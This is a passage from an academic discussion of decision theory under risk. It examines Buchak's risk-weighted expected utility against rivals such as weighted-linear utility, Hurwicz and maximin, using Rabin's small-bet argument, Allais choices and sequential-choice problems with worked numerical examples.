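Buchak is right that utilities and credences don't rank acts until we add a rule for combining them. But defenders of averaging can agree that every agent needs such a rule and still hold that averaging is the only right one. An agent's evidence doesn't tell her how to revise her beliefs either, and few people conclude that she may revise them as she pleases. Buchak recognizes that she needs a further argument, so she points out that rationality doesn't impose a single utility function on everyone and asks why it should impose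 a single attitude to risk. She leaves it to her opponents to show that averaging is compulsory. Readers who already found Bob reasonable will probably agree that the burden is on her opponents, while those who accept Savage's argument for the sure-thing principle will say that they have already met it.

### What the representation theorem proves

If Bob need not obey the sure-thing principle, which principles must he obey? Buchak answers with a representation theorem for REU, analogous to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for expected utility. Like Savage, she starts from preferences alone, without assuming any probabilities. She proves that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms, the agent maximises REU with a unique credence function, a unique risk function, and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

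Expected utility theorists accept most of these axioms too. The agent must rank all acts consistently, and she must not prefer an act that is no better in any state and worse in some that matter. Several other axioms are technical, such as the requirement that we can divide the states finely enough for a change on a small event never to reverse a strict preference.

The theories differ over which trades between states an agent must treat alike. Buchak illustrates this with a coin and four pairs of options. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent values each dollar equally, but her risk function gives a probability of ½ a weight of ⅓. These are then her values:

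| Option X | Option Y | REU of X | REU of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on heads, $150 on tails | $0 on heads, $170 on tails | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| $110 on heads, $150 on tails | $100 on heads, $170 on tails | 123.3 | 123.3 |
| $10 on heads, $50 on tails | $0 on heads, $70 on tails | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| $110 on heads, $50 on tails | $100 on heads, $70 on tails | 70 | 80 |

In every row, X pays $10 more than Y on heads and $20 less on tails. The top two rows show that raising the heads payoff from $0 to $10 can make up for the same loss on tails as raising it from $100 to $110. Under an axiom of expected utility theory called Unrestricted Tradeoff Consistency, two improvements that are equal in one such comparison must be equal in all. The agent is indifferent in the third row, so the axiom requires her to be indifferent in the fourth, but she isn't.

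Her reason is that in the first three rows heads is the worse result, so the extra $10 raises the least she can get. In the last row heads is the better result, and X takes $20 from the worse one. Buchak compares X in the first three rows to taking $20 from the richest person in a group to give $10 to the poorest. Someone can approve of that without approving of taking $20 from the poorest to give $10 to the richest.

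Buchak therefore replaces the axiom with Comonotonic Tradeoff Consistency, which requires equal improvements to stay equal only among comonotonic acts. Two acts are comonotonic if no state has a better outcome than another under one act and a worse outcome under the other.

The sure-thing principle holds under the same restriction. Among the Allais options, 1B pays less on ticket 1 than on tickets 12 to 100, while 2A pays more on ticket 1. These acts are not comonotonic, so the shared outcome on tickets 12 to 100 can affect the agent's choice. If those tickets instead paid £5 million under both options in one decision and £10 million under both in the other, every option would pay at least as much on tickets 2 to 11 as on ticket 1, and at least as much on tickets 12 to 100 as on tickets 2 to 11. Moving from £5 million to £10 million would then add r(0.89) × (u(£10m) − u(£5m)) to the value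 of both options, so the agent's preference would stay the same. With the original Allais options, she may prefer 1A now but wish to switch to 1B if she learns that one of tickets 1 to 11 has come up. She could avoid this problem by resolute choice, which means keeping to her original plan.

The preferences in the coin table could also come from pessimism, if the agent thinks the coin more likely to land on whichever side pays her less. Buchak rules this out with an axiom called Strong Comparative Probability. It requires that if an agent would rather attach the better of two prizes to one event than to another, she has the same preference for every pair of prizes, whatever happens in the remaining states. Her credences then stay the same from one gamble to the next, so any extra weight on bad outcomes must come from her risk function.

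The theorem shows that the theory is coherent, and it lets us infer an agent's risk function from her preferences. Briggs points out that the theorem shares the weaknesses of Savage's version of expected utility theory, such as requiring preferences over an implausibly large range of acts and not allowing for acts that affect which state is actual.

The uniqueness result fixes one risk function for an agent only if we describe her outcomes in a particular way and use the REU formula. If we redescribe the outcomes as Pettigrew does, the same preferences maximise expected utility. So the theorem cannot prove that cautious people have a third attitude. It also cannot show that the weaker axioms are all that reason demands, but it does give both sides a precise question to disagree about, namely whether it is rational to care where in a gamble an improvement falls.

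### Rabin's argument from small bets

Buchak has another argument that utilities cannot explain all of our caution. Many people would refuse a coin toss that costs them $10 on tails and pays $11 on heads. In *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), Matthew Rabin proved that refusing such bets has absurd consequences for someone who maximises expected utility. If her utility for money is concave and she would refuse this toss however rich or poor she was, she must also refuse any toss that costs her $100 on tails, even if it pays $1 billion on heads.

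The proof works by comparing how fast utility flattens above her present wealth with how fast it steepens below. Call the utility of the last $10 she owns d. Because she refuses the toss, the next $11 can be worth at most d to her. If she were $11 richer, she would refuse again, so the $11 after that can be worth no more than the last $10 she would then have. Those $10 are the top part of the previous $11 and, with concave utility, worth at most 10/11 of it. The same reasoning applies at each further step, so even an unlimited gain is worth at most

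d × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11d.

In the other direction, the $10 just below her last $10 must be worth at least d. If she were $20 poorer, she would still refuse the toss, so the $10 below that level must be worth at least as much as the $11 above it, which comes to at least 1.1d. Going down in steps of $20, she finds that the first step costs at least 2d, and that the minimum rises by a tenth each time. A loss of $100 is five steps and costs at least

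2d × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴), or about 12.2d.

No prize can make up for that. The same happens with larger stakes and weaker assumptions. In one of Rabin's examples, an agent refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 only while her lifetime wealth is below $350,000. At $340,000, she must then refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

A risk function lets the agent refuse the small bet without these consequences. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017) point out in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* that if she values each dollar equally, she refuses to stake $10 against $11 whenever r(½) is less than 10/21, or about 0.476. If r(½) is 0.47, she will risk $100 for any prize above about $113, and she will demand the same ratio of prize to stake for larger sums.

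Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, doubts that Rabin's theorem is so damaging to expected utility as a theory of one person's rational choices. The theorem concerns someone who, judging by her present preferences, would refuse the small bet at a range of wealth levels. Armendt would refuse to risk $100 to win $110 now, but thinks he would accept if he had another $100,000, in which case the proof does not apply to him. Other people may differ. In an experiment by Cox and colleagues, described by Bleichrodt and colleagues, most of 41 German students preferred a sure sum to an even chance of €110 more or €100 less, at every level tested from €3,000 to €110,000.

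A more serious difficulty for Buchak is that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility, as Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*. William Neilson had already suggested how to adapt the bet for theories like REU. We find the probability to which the agent gives a weight of ½, which is about 0.71 if r(p) = p², and offer her a bet with that chance of winning $11 and otherwise losing $10. The win and the loss then have equal weight in her calculation, as they do for an expected utility maximiser facing a fair coin. If she would refuse this bet at every level of wealth, Rabin's proof applies to her too.

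Bleichrodt and colleagues made this offer to 77 students in Rotterdam, with stakes in euros. At even odds, 88% refused the bet. On average, the students gave a weight of ½ to a probability of 0.63. When the experimenters set each student's chance of winning to the probability that student weighted at ½, 74% still refused. A risk function could therefore account for only a small part of their caution.

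The researchers think the students counted losses from their present position about twice as heavily as gains. To check this, they described one choice in two ways. In one version, each student had €11 extra and could take a bet that would win €11 or lose €10. In the other, each had €1 extra and chose between a sure €10 and a gamble for €21 or nothing. In both versions, playing safe left the student with €11 and gambling left €22 or €1, but 78% played safe in the first version and 62% in the second. If an agent's outcomes are her final amounts of money, neither EU nor REU allows her to treat the two versions differently.

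Rabin's theorem is thus a good reason to doubt that concave utility explains why people refuse small bets, but a weaker reason to think that a risk function does. The Allais choices are better evidence for Buchak's view, since none of their options involves a loss.

### One risk function for every gamble

Armendt's main objection is to the agent's using one risk function for everything. He compares a gamble that wins or loses 10 units of utility with one that wins or loses a billion, and suggests thinking of the larger loss as something like slow death by torture. If the agent's present situation has a utility of 0 and r(p) = p², she should accept either gamble exactly when her chance of winning is above about 0.71. She cannot demand better odds in the larger gamble on the ground that torture is so terrible, because its utility already reflects that. Armendt asks whether it would be irrational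 for her to be more cautious when so much more is at stake.

He illustrates the problem with imaginary traffic laws. In Ohio, drivers must obey the posted speed limit. In California, they may depart from it in any way they like, provided they always do so in the same way. Californian drivers have more freedom, but they might reasonably wonder why they have to be uniform.

Buchak can reply that expected utility theory is even stricter, since it allows only r(p) = p. Armendt accepts this, but the demand for uniformity is harder for Buchak to justify. Defenders of expected utility hold that averaging is the correct way to evaluate any gamble, so they require it everywhere. Buchak lets each agent decide how to trade security against opportunity, so she needs a reason why the agent must make that decision once for all gambles.

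Armendt asks which axiom is responsible and finds no clear answer. The most likely source is Comonotonic Tradeoff Consistency, which lets the value of a trade depend on how the states rank but not on how much is at stake. Someone who grew more cautious as the gap between the best and worst outcomes widened would tend to violate this axiom, because they would find two improvements equal in one gamble and unequal in another that ranked the states in the same order. Buchak's defence of the axiom explains why rank may matter, but gives no reason why the size of the gap must not. Some other theories tie caution to the outcomes themselves. Weighted-linear utility, for example, lets an outcome's weight depend on how good it is.

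Gains and losses raise a similar problem. Many people would take $490 for sure over an even chance of $1,000, but would rather face an even chance of losing $1,000 than lose $490 for sure. For an agent who values each dollar equally, the first preference requires r(½) to be below 0.49 and the second requires it to be above 0.51, so no single risk function allows both. Buchak does not try to fit such preferences into her theory, and some of them may well be irrational, since merely redescribing the options can change which outcomes people count as losses. But Armendt points out that a strategy has a starting point. If it can be rational for an agent to care about how a gamble's outcomes are arranged, it is not obvious why it would be irrational for her to care about which of them would leave her worse off than she is now.

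## Other theories that give risk its own weight

Armendt objected that REU requires a cautious agent to be equally cautious whether she might lose a little or a great deal. Weighted-linear utility, which the economist Soo Hong Chew proposed in 1983, avoids this by giving each outcome its own weight. In *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024), Williamson and Bottomley defend it as a better account of rational choice than EU or REU.

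### Weights on outcomes

In this theory, every outcome x has a positive weight w(x) as well as a utility u(x). If an act yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its value is

WLU(A) = [p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)]

If all the weights are equal, they cancel out and leave expected utility. A cautious agent gives worse outcomes more weight. Suppose she values each unit of money equally, and her weights are 3 for getting nothing and 1 for getting three units. For a coin toss that pays three units or nothing, the numerator is ½ × 1 × 3 + ½ × 3 × 0 = 1.5 and the denominator is ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. The toss is therefore worth 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 to her, the same as under REU with r(p) = p².

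The two agents reach this number differently. In REU, getting nothing has extra weight because it is the worst outcome of this gamble. In weighted-linear utility, it has a weight of 3 in every gamble, even one where it is the best outcome.

This allows her caution to grow with the stakes. Armendt describes two gambles, one in which she wins or loses 10 units of utility and one in which she wins or loses a billion. She accepts a gamble if the chance of winning times the weight of the win exceeds the chance of losing times the weight of the loss. If losing a billion has 99 times the weight of winning a billion, she needs more than a 99% chance of winning, but she can still accept the small gamble at barely better than even odds. Williamson and Bottomley object that both EU and REU require risk to matter in the same way for loose change and for millions.

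But the weights can't fall too steeply as outcomes improve. Suppose outcomes with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 have weights of 12, 3 and 1. A one-in-ten chance of the middle outcome, with the worst one otherwise, is worth 0.3/11.1, or about 0.027. The same chance of the best outcome is worth 0.2/10.9, or about 0.018, so the agent prefers the chance of the middle outcome. To prevent this when the worst possible outcome has a utility of 0, w(x) × u(x) must rise with u(x).

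So two similar outcomes that are both far better than the worst must have almost the same weight. An agent who values each dollar equally can refuse Rabin's toss, which wins $11 or loses $10, only when she is within $220 of the worst possible outcome. REU has no such restriction, because any rising risk function respects dominance.

The theory allows the Allais choices. Let £0, £1 million and £5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, as before, and weights of 12, 1 and 1. Then 1A is worth 1 and 1B is worth 1.09/1.11, or about 0.98, while 2A is worth about 0.010 and 2B about 0.018, so the agent takes 1A and 2B. An outcome's effect on a gamble's value depends on the outcome's weight and on how far its utility lies from that value. £0 lies far below the value of 1B, so the one ticket that pays nothing is a serious drawback. 2A and 2B are both worth so little that £0 lies only slightly below them,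 so the extra ticket that pays nothing in 2B matters much less.

### Betweenness

Williamson and Bottomley also object that REU violates betweenness, a principle they think philosophers have overlooked. If an agent is indifferent between two options, betweenness requires her to be indifferent between either option and a mixture of the two, meaning a gamble that yields one or the other. If she prefers one option, she must rank the mixture between them.

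Weighted-linear utility satisfies betweenness because, when a coin flip decides between two acts, the numerator of the mixture's value is the average of the acts' numerators, and the denominator is the average of their denominators. If each act is worth 0.75, each numerator is 0.75 times its denominator. The same is true of the averages, so the mixture is also worth 0.75.

In REU with r(p) = p², the agent is indifferent between a sure 0.75 units and a fair coin toss that pays 3 units or nothing. Suppose she flips another fair coin to decide which to take. She has a ¼ chance of 3, a ½ chance of 0.75 and a ¼ chance of nothing, which is worth (¾)² × 0.75 + (¼)² × 2.25, or about 0.56. She would give up almost 0.19 of the sure sum to avoid the extra flip, although she doesn't mind which option she gets. Every strictly convex risk function makes an agent dislike such mixtures, and every strictly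 concave one makes her like them.

This does look odd, because however the extra coin lands, the agent will have an option that she considers as good as the other. But Buchak can answer that this argument relies on evaluating the mixture one branch at a time, as Savage's argument for the sure-thing principle does, and that she has already rejected that way of evaluating gambles. The mixture takes away the guarantee of 0.75 and gives only a ¼ chance of 3 in return, which a cautious agent may think is a bad trade.

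Defenders of weighted-linear utility are in an awkward position here because they accept betweenness but give up independence. Independence covers mixing two options with any third option, while betweenness covers only mixing them with each other. If branch-by-branch reasoning is sound, it seems to support independence too, and then the Allais choices are irrational. If it isn't sound, betweenness needs another defence. One possible defence is that adding a third option changes how good the gamble is overall, and so how much its bad outcomes matter, while mixing two equally good options changes neither. But someone who dislikes the extra coin flip that mixing introduces will deny that the mixture is as good as its parts.

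Other theories also keep betweenness and drop independence. *Responses to Puzzles* (Sarver 2024) sets out one of them, the disappointment theory that Faruk Gul published in 1991. Gul's theory gives extra weight to outcomes that fall short of the gamble's own value. The agent starts from the gamble's expected utility and subtracts β times the expected shortfall. With β = 2, the coin toss is again worth 0.75, because 1.5 − 2 × ½ × (0.75 − 0) = 0.75. In this theory, caution doesn't depend on the stakes. If every utility is multiplied by a million, so is the value of every gamble, and the agent's choices stay the same.

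Weighted-linear utility also makes it harder to infer an agent's attitudes from her choices. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 3 and weights of 3, 1.8 and 1. An agent with these values ranks all gambles among the three outcomes exactly as an expected utility maximiser with utilities of 0, 1.8 and 3 would. We can't tell from her preferences whether she cares more about bad outcomes or just gets less from each further unit. Some weights can't be absorbed into the utilities in this way, which is why the theory can allow the Allais choices. But some other combination of utilities and weights always fits the same preferences. Buchak's theorem, by contrast, yields a single risk function once we have fixed the outcomes and the formula. The ambiguity in weighted-linear utility is a real drawback for anyone who wants to distinguish Buchak's Alice, who has little use for more than $50,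 from her Bob, who wants a guarantee.

### Rules without probabilities

EU, REU and weighted-linear utility all require the agent to have credences. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, describes rules for agents too uncertain to assign probabilities. He traces these rules to researchers at the Cowles Commission in Chicago. Maximin tells the agent to choose an act whose worst outcome is as good as possible. Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, credits it to Abraham Wald's work of 1945. The worst result of the coin toss is nothing, so under maximin the toss has a value of 0 and any sure gain is better.

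Leonard Hurwicz proposed a less gloomy rule in 1951. The agent chooses a number λ between 0 and 1 and gives each act the value

λ × (its best utility) + (1 − λ) × (its worst utility)

With λ = ¼, the coin toss is worth ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 0 = 0.75. The Hurwicz criterion becomes maximin when λ = 0 and maximax when λ = 1. Maximax ranks options only by their best outcomes.

Maximin ignores everything except an act's worst outcome. If one act yields 0 or ½ depending on the state, and another yields 0 or 1 in the same states, maximin permits either, although the second is never worse and may be better. Pettigrew therefore adds a clause that forbids an option if some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The Hurwicz criterion needs a similar clause because it ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes.

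The Hurwicz criterion also favours 1A and 2B if λ, the weight on the best outcome, is ¼ and the prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The values are 1 for 1A, 0.5 for 1B, 0.25 for 2A and 0.5 for 2B. But the criterion uses only the best and worst outcomes, so the agent would choose 2B even if only one ticket in a million paid £5 million. Someone who didn't know the odds might accept that, but Allais told his readers how many tickets there were.

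### Infinite weight on the worst outcome

Buchak points out that the Hurwicz criterion, like maximin, is a limiting case of her formula. Its risk function gives every probability strictly between 0 and 1 a weight of λ. Because the risk functions for both rules are flat in places, improving some outcomes does not change a gamble's value. This conflicts with her account of means-end reasoning, in which a better outcome in any state that might be actual must add to the gamble's value.

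In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) finds another way to put the worst outcome first. He gives each outcome a weight equal to r(the probability of doing at least that well) minus r(the probability of doing better), where r is Buchak's risk function. For the coin toss with r(p) = p², the weights are ¼ for winning and ¾ for getting nothing. They add up to 1 only because r runs from 0 to 1. If it ran from 0 to 2, every gamble's value would double and the agent's preferences would stay the same. Easwaran shows that no finite range produces anything new.

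The function r(p) = −log(1 − p) has an infinite range. It starts at 0 and grows without limit as p approaches 1, so it gives a gamble's worst outcome infinite weight. If two gambles have different worst outcomes, the agent prefers the one with the better worst outcome, whatever else they offer. If the worst outcomes are equally good, she sets the utility of those outcomes to 0 and compares the gambles' other outcomes.

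Easwaran compares a coin toss for 2 or 0 with a gamble that has equal chances of 2, x and 0. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent when x = 1. With the logarithmic function, the coin toss scores 2 × log 2, or about 1.39, and the other gamble scores 2 × log 1.5 + x × log 2, or about 0.81 + 0.69x. These are equal when x is about 0.83, so an agent who uses this function accepts a smaller middle prize in return for a lower chance of getting nothing. With another function of the same kind, r(p) = tan(πp/2), the value of x is about 0.73. Maximin ranks the two gambles equally for any x that is not negative, so it cannot distinguish these agents.

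The rule therefore keeps Buchak's requirement that every improvement count, but violates the two axioms she uses to rule out infinite weights. Leximin violates those two and two more. It compares gambles by their worst outcomes and the chances of those outcomes, moves up to the next worst when there is a tie, and ignores how large the differences are. Ordinary maximin violates all four axioms and another two.

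Easwaran's method can also put infinite weight on the median outcome, or on both the best and worst outcomes. When the best and worst outcomes both have infinite weight, the agent often has no ranking of two options. For example, compared with a sure unit, a coin toss for three units or nothing has a better best outcome and a worse worst outcome, and no finite difference can decide between them.

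An infinitely cautious agent still makes extreme choices even if it respects dominance. It prefers a sure 0.01 to a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.999999 and otherwise nothing. Easwaran points out that for any one comparison like this, an ordinary risk function with a large enough finite weight at the bottom produces the same preference for the same reason. But no single ordinary function produces all of these preferences, because an agent with finite weights will always accept a small enough risk of the worst outcome.

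### Where the rules come apart

With the numbers chosen above, REU, weighted-linear utility and the Hurwicz criterion all give the coin toss a value of 0.75, but their values differ once the chance of winning changes. The table uses the same prizes (three units or nothing) and the same weights.

| Rule | Even chance of 3 | 90% chance of 3 | 10% chance of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
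| REU, r(p) = p² | 0.75 | 2.43 | 0.03 |
| Weighted-linear, weights 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.11 |
| Hurwicz, λ = ¼ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Hurwicz rule ignores the probability of winning, so whether it is cautious or reckless depends on the odds. With a 90% chance of winning, the REU and weighted-linear agents both prefer the gamble to a sure unit, while the Hurwicz agent still refuses it. With a 10% chance, the Hurwicz agent values the gamble more highly than an expected utility maximiser does.

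The gap between REU and weighted-linear utility in this table is less significant, because it comes from the choice of r(p) = p². With r(p) = p/(3 − 2p), REU gives exactly the weighted-linear values for every gamble that pays either three units or nothing. *Prospect theory in betweenness form for binary lotteries* finds a similar overlap in data. Prospect theory is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose, and it too transforms probabilities. The main experiment supporting this in one of its founding papers used only two-outcome gambles, and a model that satisfies betweenness fits the results even better.

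Weighted-linear theory and REU can value a gamble differently when it has a third outcome. The earlier mixture gives a ¼ chance of 3, a ½ chance of 0.75 and a ¼ chance of nothing. By betweenness, its weighted-linear value is 0.75, whatever weight the middle outcome has. The REU agent with the matching risk function values it at ½ × 0.75 + 1/10 × 2.25 = 0.6, so she would prefer a sure 0.7 to the gamble, but the weighted-linear agent would not.

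## Sequences of choices and guaranteed losses

A rule that looks sensible for a single gamble can turn out badly when an agent applies it to several in a row. In *Lecture 4*, Pettigrew (2025) gives an example in which two bookmakers offer bets on an upcoming match played by Paolini, a tennis player. The first sells a bet that costs £1 and pays £3 if Paolini wins. The second then sells a bet that costs £1 and pays £3 if she loses.

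| | Paolini wins | Paolini loses |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on her winning | 2 | −1 |
| Bet on her losing | −1 | 2 |
| Both bets | 1 | 1 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent thinks the match is even, values each pound equally and has the risk function r(p) = p². Each bet on its own is worth −1 + (½)² × 3 = −0.25 to her. She therefore declines the first bet and then the second, and gains nothing. If she had taken both, she would have gained £1 whoever won.

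An expected utility maximiser cannot end up in this position. If her credence in a win is p, the first bet has an expected utility of 3p − 1, so she declines it only if p is at most ⅓, and she declines the second only if p is at least ⅔. The other cautious rules do no better than REU here. Maximin values each bet at −1. The Hurwicz criterion with λ = ¼ gives −0.25, and so does weighted-linear utility if losing has three times the weight of winning. Pettigrew holds that every way of handling uncertainty and risk that doesn't amount to maximising expected utility leads to this kind of trouble in some sequence of choices.

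The cautious agent only misses a gain, but a risk-seeking agent can lose money. If r(p) is the square root of p, a bet that wins 1 or loses 2 at even odds is worth about −2 + 0.71 × 3 = 0.12 to her, so she will buy two such bets on opposite results and lose 1 for certain.

These arguments assume that the bets pay in something whose utility adds up, so that winning 2 and losing 1 is worth the same as gaining 1. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that there may be no such commodity. But the assumption is close enough to the truth when the stakes are a few pounds.

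### Looking ahead

The agent declined both bets because she considered each as if it were the only one. Decision theorists call this myopic or naive choice. A foresighted agent, usually called sophisticated, predicts her later choices and takes them as given when she chooses now. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it, even when she would later prefer to depart from it.

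If the agent knows that both bookmakers are coming, she can secure a sure gain by predicting her own choices. If she buys the first bet, she will also buy the second, because it will move her from a position worth −0.25 to a sure gain of 1. If she declines the first, she will decline the second too and end up with 0. She therefore buys both.

Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, makes the same point in answer to the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce's character Jacob also has r(p) = p². One bookmaker will sell him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with a probability of 0.3 occurs. Another will buy that bet from him for 50 cents. On its own, the bet is worth 9 cents to Jacob, and he would want 51 cents to sell it. If he is myopic, he refuses both offers and forgoes a sure 40 cents. Joyce pointed out that once Jacob has refused the first offer, he has no reason to accept the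 second. Buchak agrees, but says that Jacob will not refuse the first, because he can rank the four combinations of accepting and refusing before he starts, and accepting both is the best.

Buchak thinks Jacob can miss the 40 cents without being irrational if he doesn't know about the second bookmaker, because he never knowingly turns down free money. If he thinks a second offer is possible, he should take its probability into account.

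We can work out what this means for the tennis bets. Let q be the probability that the second bookmaker turns up. The agent considers buying the first bet and then buying the second if she can. This gives her a gain of 1 with probability q, and otherwise an even chance of winning 2 or losing 1. Its value is

−1 + 2 × ((1 + q)/2)² + ((1 − q)/2)²

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than ⅓. If she thinks a second offer less likely than that, she should decline the first bet, and she will sometimes regret it. An expected utility maximiser with the same credences never would, since she buys the first bet anyway. But it is hard to call the cautious agent's regret a sign of irrationality, when the second offer was one she had good reason not to expect.

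### When foresight is not enough

In *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), Briggs describes a case in which a cautious agent knows in advance every choice she will face and still does worse than she could have. The case uses the Allais choice between 1A, a sure £1 million, and 1B, which offers a chance of £5 million but pays nothing if ticket 1 is drawn. With the earlier utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the prizes, an agent with r(p) = p² values 1A at 1 and 1B at 0.9901.

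Before she chooses, someone offers her a small bonus, with a utility of 0.005, to hear whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If she hears that it is, 1A is still worth 1 to her, leaving the bonus aside, but 1B is now a 10/11 chance of £5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she will take 1B. If she hears that it is not, both options pay £1 million and her choice makes no difference. Listening therefore amounts to taking 1B with the bonus added.

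| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Refuse to listen and take 1A | 1 |
| Listen, then take 1B | 0.9951 |
| Listen, then take 1A | 1.005 |

A foresighted agent knows that she will not carry out the last plan, so she compares only the first two. She turns down both the bonus and the information and takes 1A. Whichever ticket comes up, she is 0.005 worse off than if she had accepted both and then taken 1A. Briggs thinks that this guaranteed loss, though tiny, makes her irrational even by her own standards.

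The case draws on an argument that the economist Peter Hammond gave in 1988. Suppose the organiser of the Allais lottery first reveals whether the ticket is one of the first eleven, and lets the agent choose only if it is. She then chooses between £1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of £5 million. Hammond's two main assumptions are that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, and that an agent should end up with the same prospects whether she chooses step by step or all at once in advance.

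The first assumption implies that the agent must make the same choice in both Allais decisions once she knows that the ticket is one of the first eleven, because her remaining options are the same in both. The decisions differ only in what she would have received on tickets that were not drawn. The second assumption implies that her choices in advance must match as well, so she must choose either 1A and 2A or 1B and 2B. Hammond applies the same reasoning to mixtures of any options to derive independence in general, and with it most of expected utility theory.

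Anyone who wants to choose 1A and 2B has to give up one of Hammond's assumptions. The foresighted agent gives up the second, because she takes 1A if she chooses in advance but 1B if she chooses after the announcement. The resolute agent gives up the first. She listens, collects the bonus and takes 1A, because that was the best plan at the start.

### Keeping to a plan one no longer likes

Mark Machina, in 1989, and Edward McClennen, in 1990, defended giving up the first assumption. McClennen mainly argues that resolute agents do better than foresighted ones by their own standards, as the bonus in Briggs's case illustrates. Machina argues that a risk an agent has run can still matter to her once it is over. He imagines a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. After the toss, the losing child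 asks her to toss again, since she still prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat away outright. She can reasonably refuse, because he has had his chance.

The example is persuasive, but a defender of expected utility can say that the mother cares about fairness, which we can include in the outcomes. The agent in Briggs's case has no such concern. When she hears that the ticket is one of the first eleven, she has to take something worth 1 to her instead of something worth 1.65. Her only reason is a plan she made earlier, when other tickets could still have come up, to protect a guarantee. Critics of resolute choice doubt that it can be rational to act against one's own preferences like this.

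Buchak connects the two kinds of choice with two views of what an agent is, but does not say which kind is right. On the time-slice view, a person is a series of selves, each of which decides for itself. I can influence my later self by offering her rewards or removing some of her options, but I cannot choose for her, any more than I can choose for a friend. The agent at the start of Briggs's case can therefore only listen or refuse to listen. "Listen, then take 1A" is not an option for her, so she does nothing wrong by failing to choose it.

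Briggs anticipates this reply. The agent can listen and then take 1A, so the whole plan is available to her even if she can't choose all of it at once. Buchak answers that this makes sense only if one agent exists throughout and controls what she does over time. But on that view she should choose a plan and carry it out rather than treat her later choices as fixed, and then she gets the bonus.

To defend the time-slice view, Buchak imagines two people with the same attitudes as the agent. One decides whether to listen, and the other then chooses between 1A and 1B. The first will refuse to listen, and both will end up with a result they like less than one they could have reached together. Most theorists consider this unfortunate but neither person irrational, since each does the best they can given what the other will do. According to Pettigrew, David Christensen made a similar reply in 1996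 to arguments about sure losses. If different people can together suffer a sure loss without being irrational, so can one person's successive selves.

In defending REU, Buchak grants that it is irrational to choose a plan when another available plan is better in every state, and that a myopic cautious agent does this. She also grants that anyone who accepts foresighted choice, and thinks it irrational to end up where Briggs's agent does, must reject REU. She argues that these two views fit badly together. That seems right, but on the time-slice view we should treat a woman who turns down free money, because she expects to act against her present wishes a minute later, as we would treat two strangers who fail to cooperate. Most people think they have more control over their own next move than over a stranger's. Buchak suggests that those who think this should probably prefer resolute choice,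 and they must then accept that an agent can have a good reason to take 1 over 1.65.

### Losses that may be repaid elsewhere

Pettigrew considers another defence, which concedes that the agent handles some sequences badly but holds that these are rare and that her way of choosing may do well enough in others to make up for them. He tests this with two sequences that the agent considers equally likely. Sequence A offers the tennis bets, first on Paolini winning and then on her losing. Sequence B offers the bet on her winning, then offers the same bet again. The match is even, and the agent is very cautious, with r(p) = p³.

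Each bet on its own is worth −1 + ⅛ × 3 = −0.625 to her, so she declines all of them, and in Sequence A she misses a sure gain. Now suppose she can choose a plan before she knows which sequence she will face. The first bet is the same in both, so her plan must either accept it in both or decline it in both. The table gives the results of four plans, with their values for this agent and for a less cautious one.

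| Plan | A, wins | A, loses | B, wins | B, loses | Value, r(p) = p³ | Value, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline every bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept every bet | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | −0.69 | −0.13 |
| Accept the first bet only | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −0.63 | −0.25 |
| Accept the first, and the second only in A | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.14 | 0.19 |

The very cautious agent prefers declining every bet to any other plan, including the four not listed. She can see missing the gain in Sequence A as worthwhile, because any plan that secures it exposes her to a loss in Sequence B, which worries her more.

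This reply works only for some agents and some sequences. With r(p) = p², the last plan is better than declining everything, so the agent fails by her own standards when she misses the gain. Even with r(p) = p³, declining everything is no longer the best plan once the probability of Sequence A exceeds about 0.58. It is right to use the agent's own risk function to value her caution in Sequence B, even though that caution earns her nothing there and only spares her a risk, because the charge was that cautious agents do badly by their own standards.

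### Thoma's dilemma

Bets on opposite results of a tennis match cancel out exactly, which seldom happens outside examples. Most risks in ordinary life are more or less independent. Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that these independent risks cause a deeper problem for REU.

In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson reported that he had offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series must also refuse the hundred. Yet the colleague's answer sounds sensible, because the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of an overall loss.

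REU allows both of the colleague's answers. Take $100 as the unit, so that each toss wins 2 or loses 1, and let r(p) = p². One toss is worth −0.25. Two tosses give a ¼ chance of 4, a ½ chance of 1 and a ¼ chance of −2, which is worth

−2 + (¾)² × 3 + (¼)² × 3 = −0.125

Three tosses can end at −3, 0, 3 or 6, and are worth

−3 + (⅞)² × 3 + (½)² × 3 + (⅛)² × 3 ≈ 0.09

so the agent accepts three tosses as a package, although she would refuse one or two.

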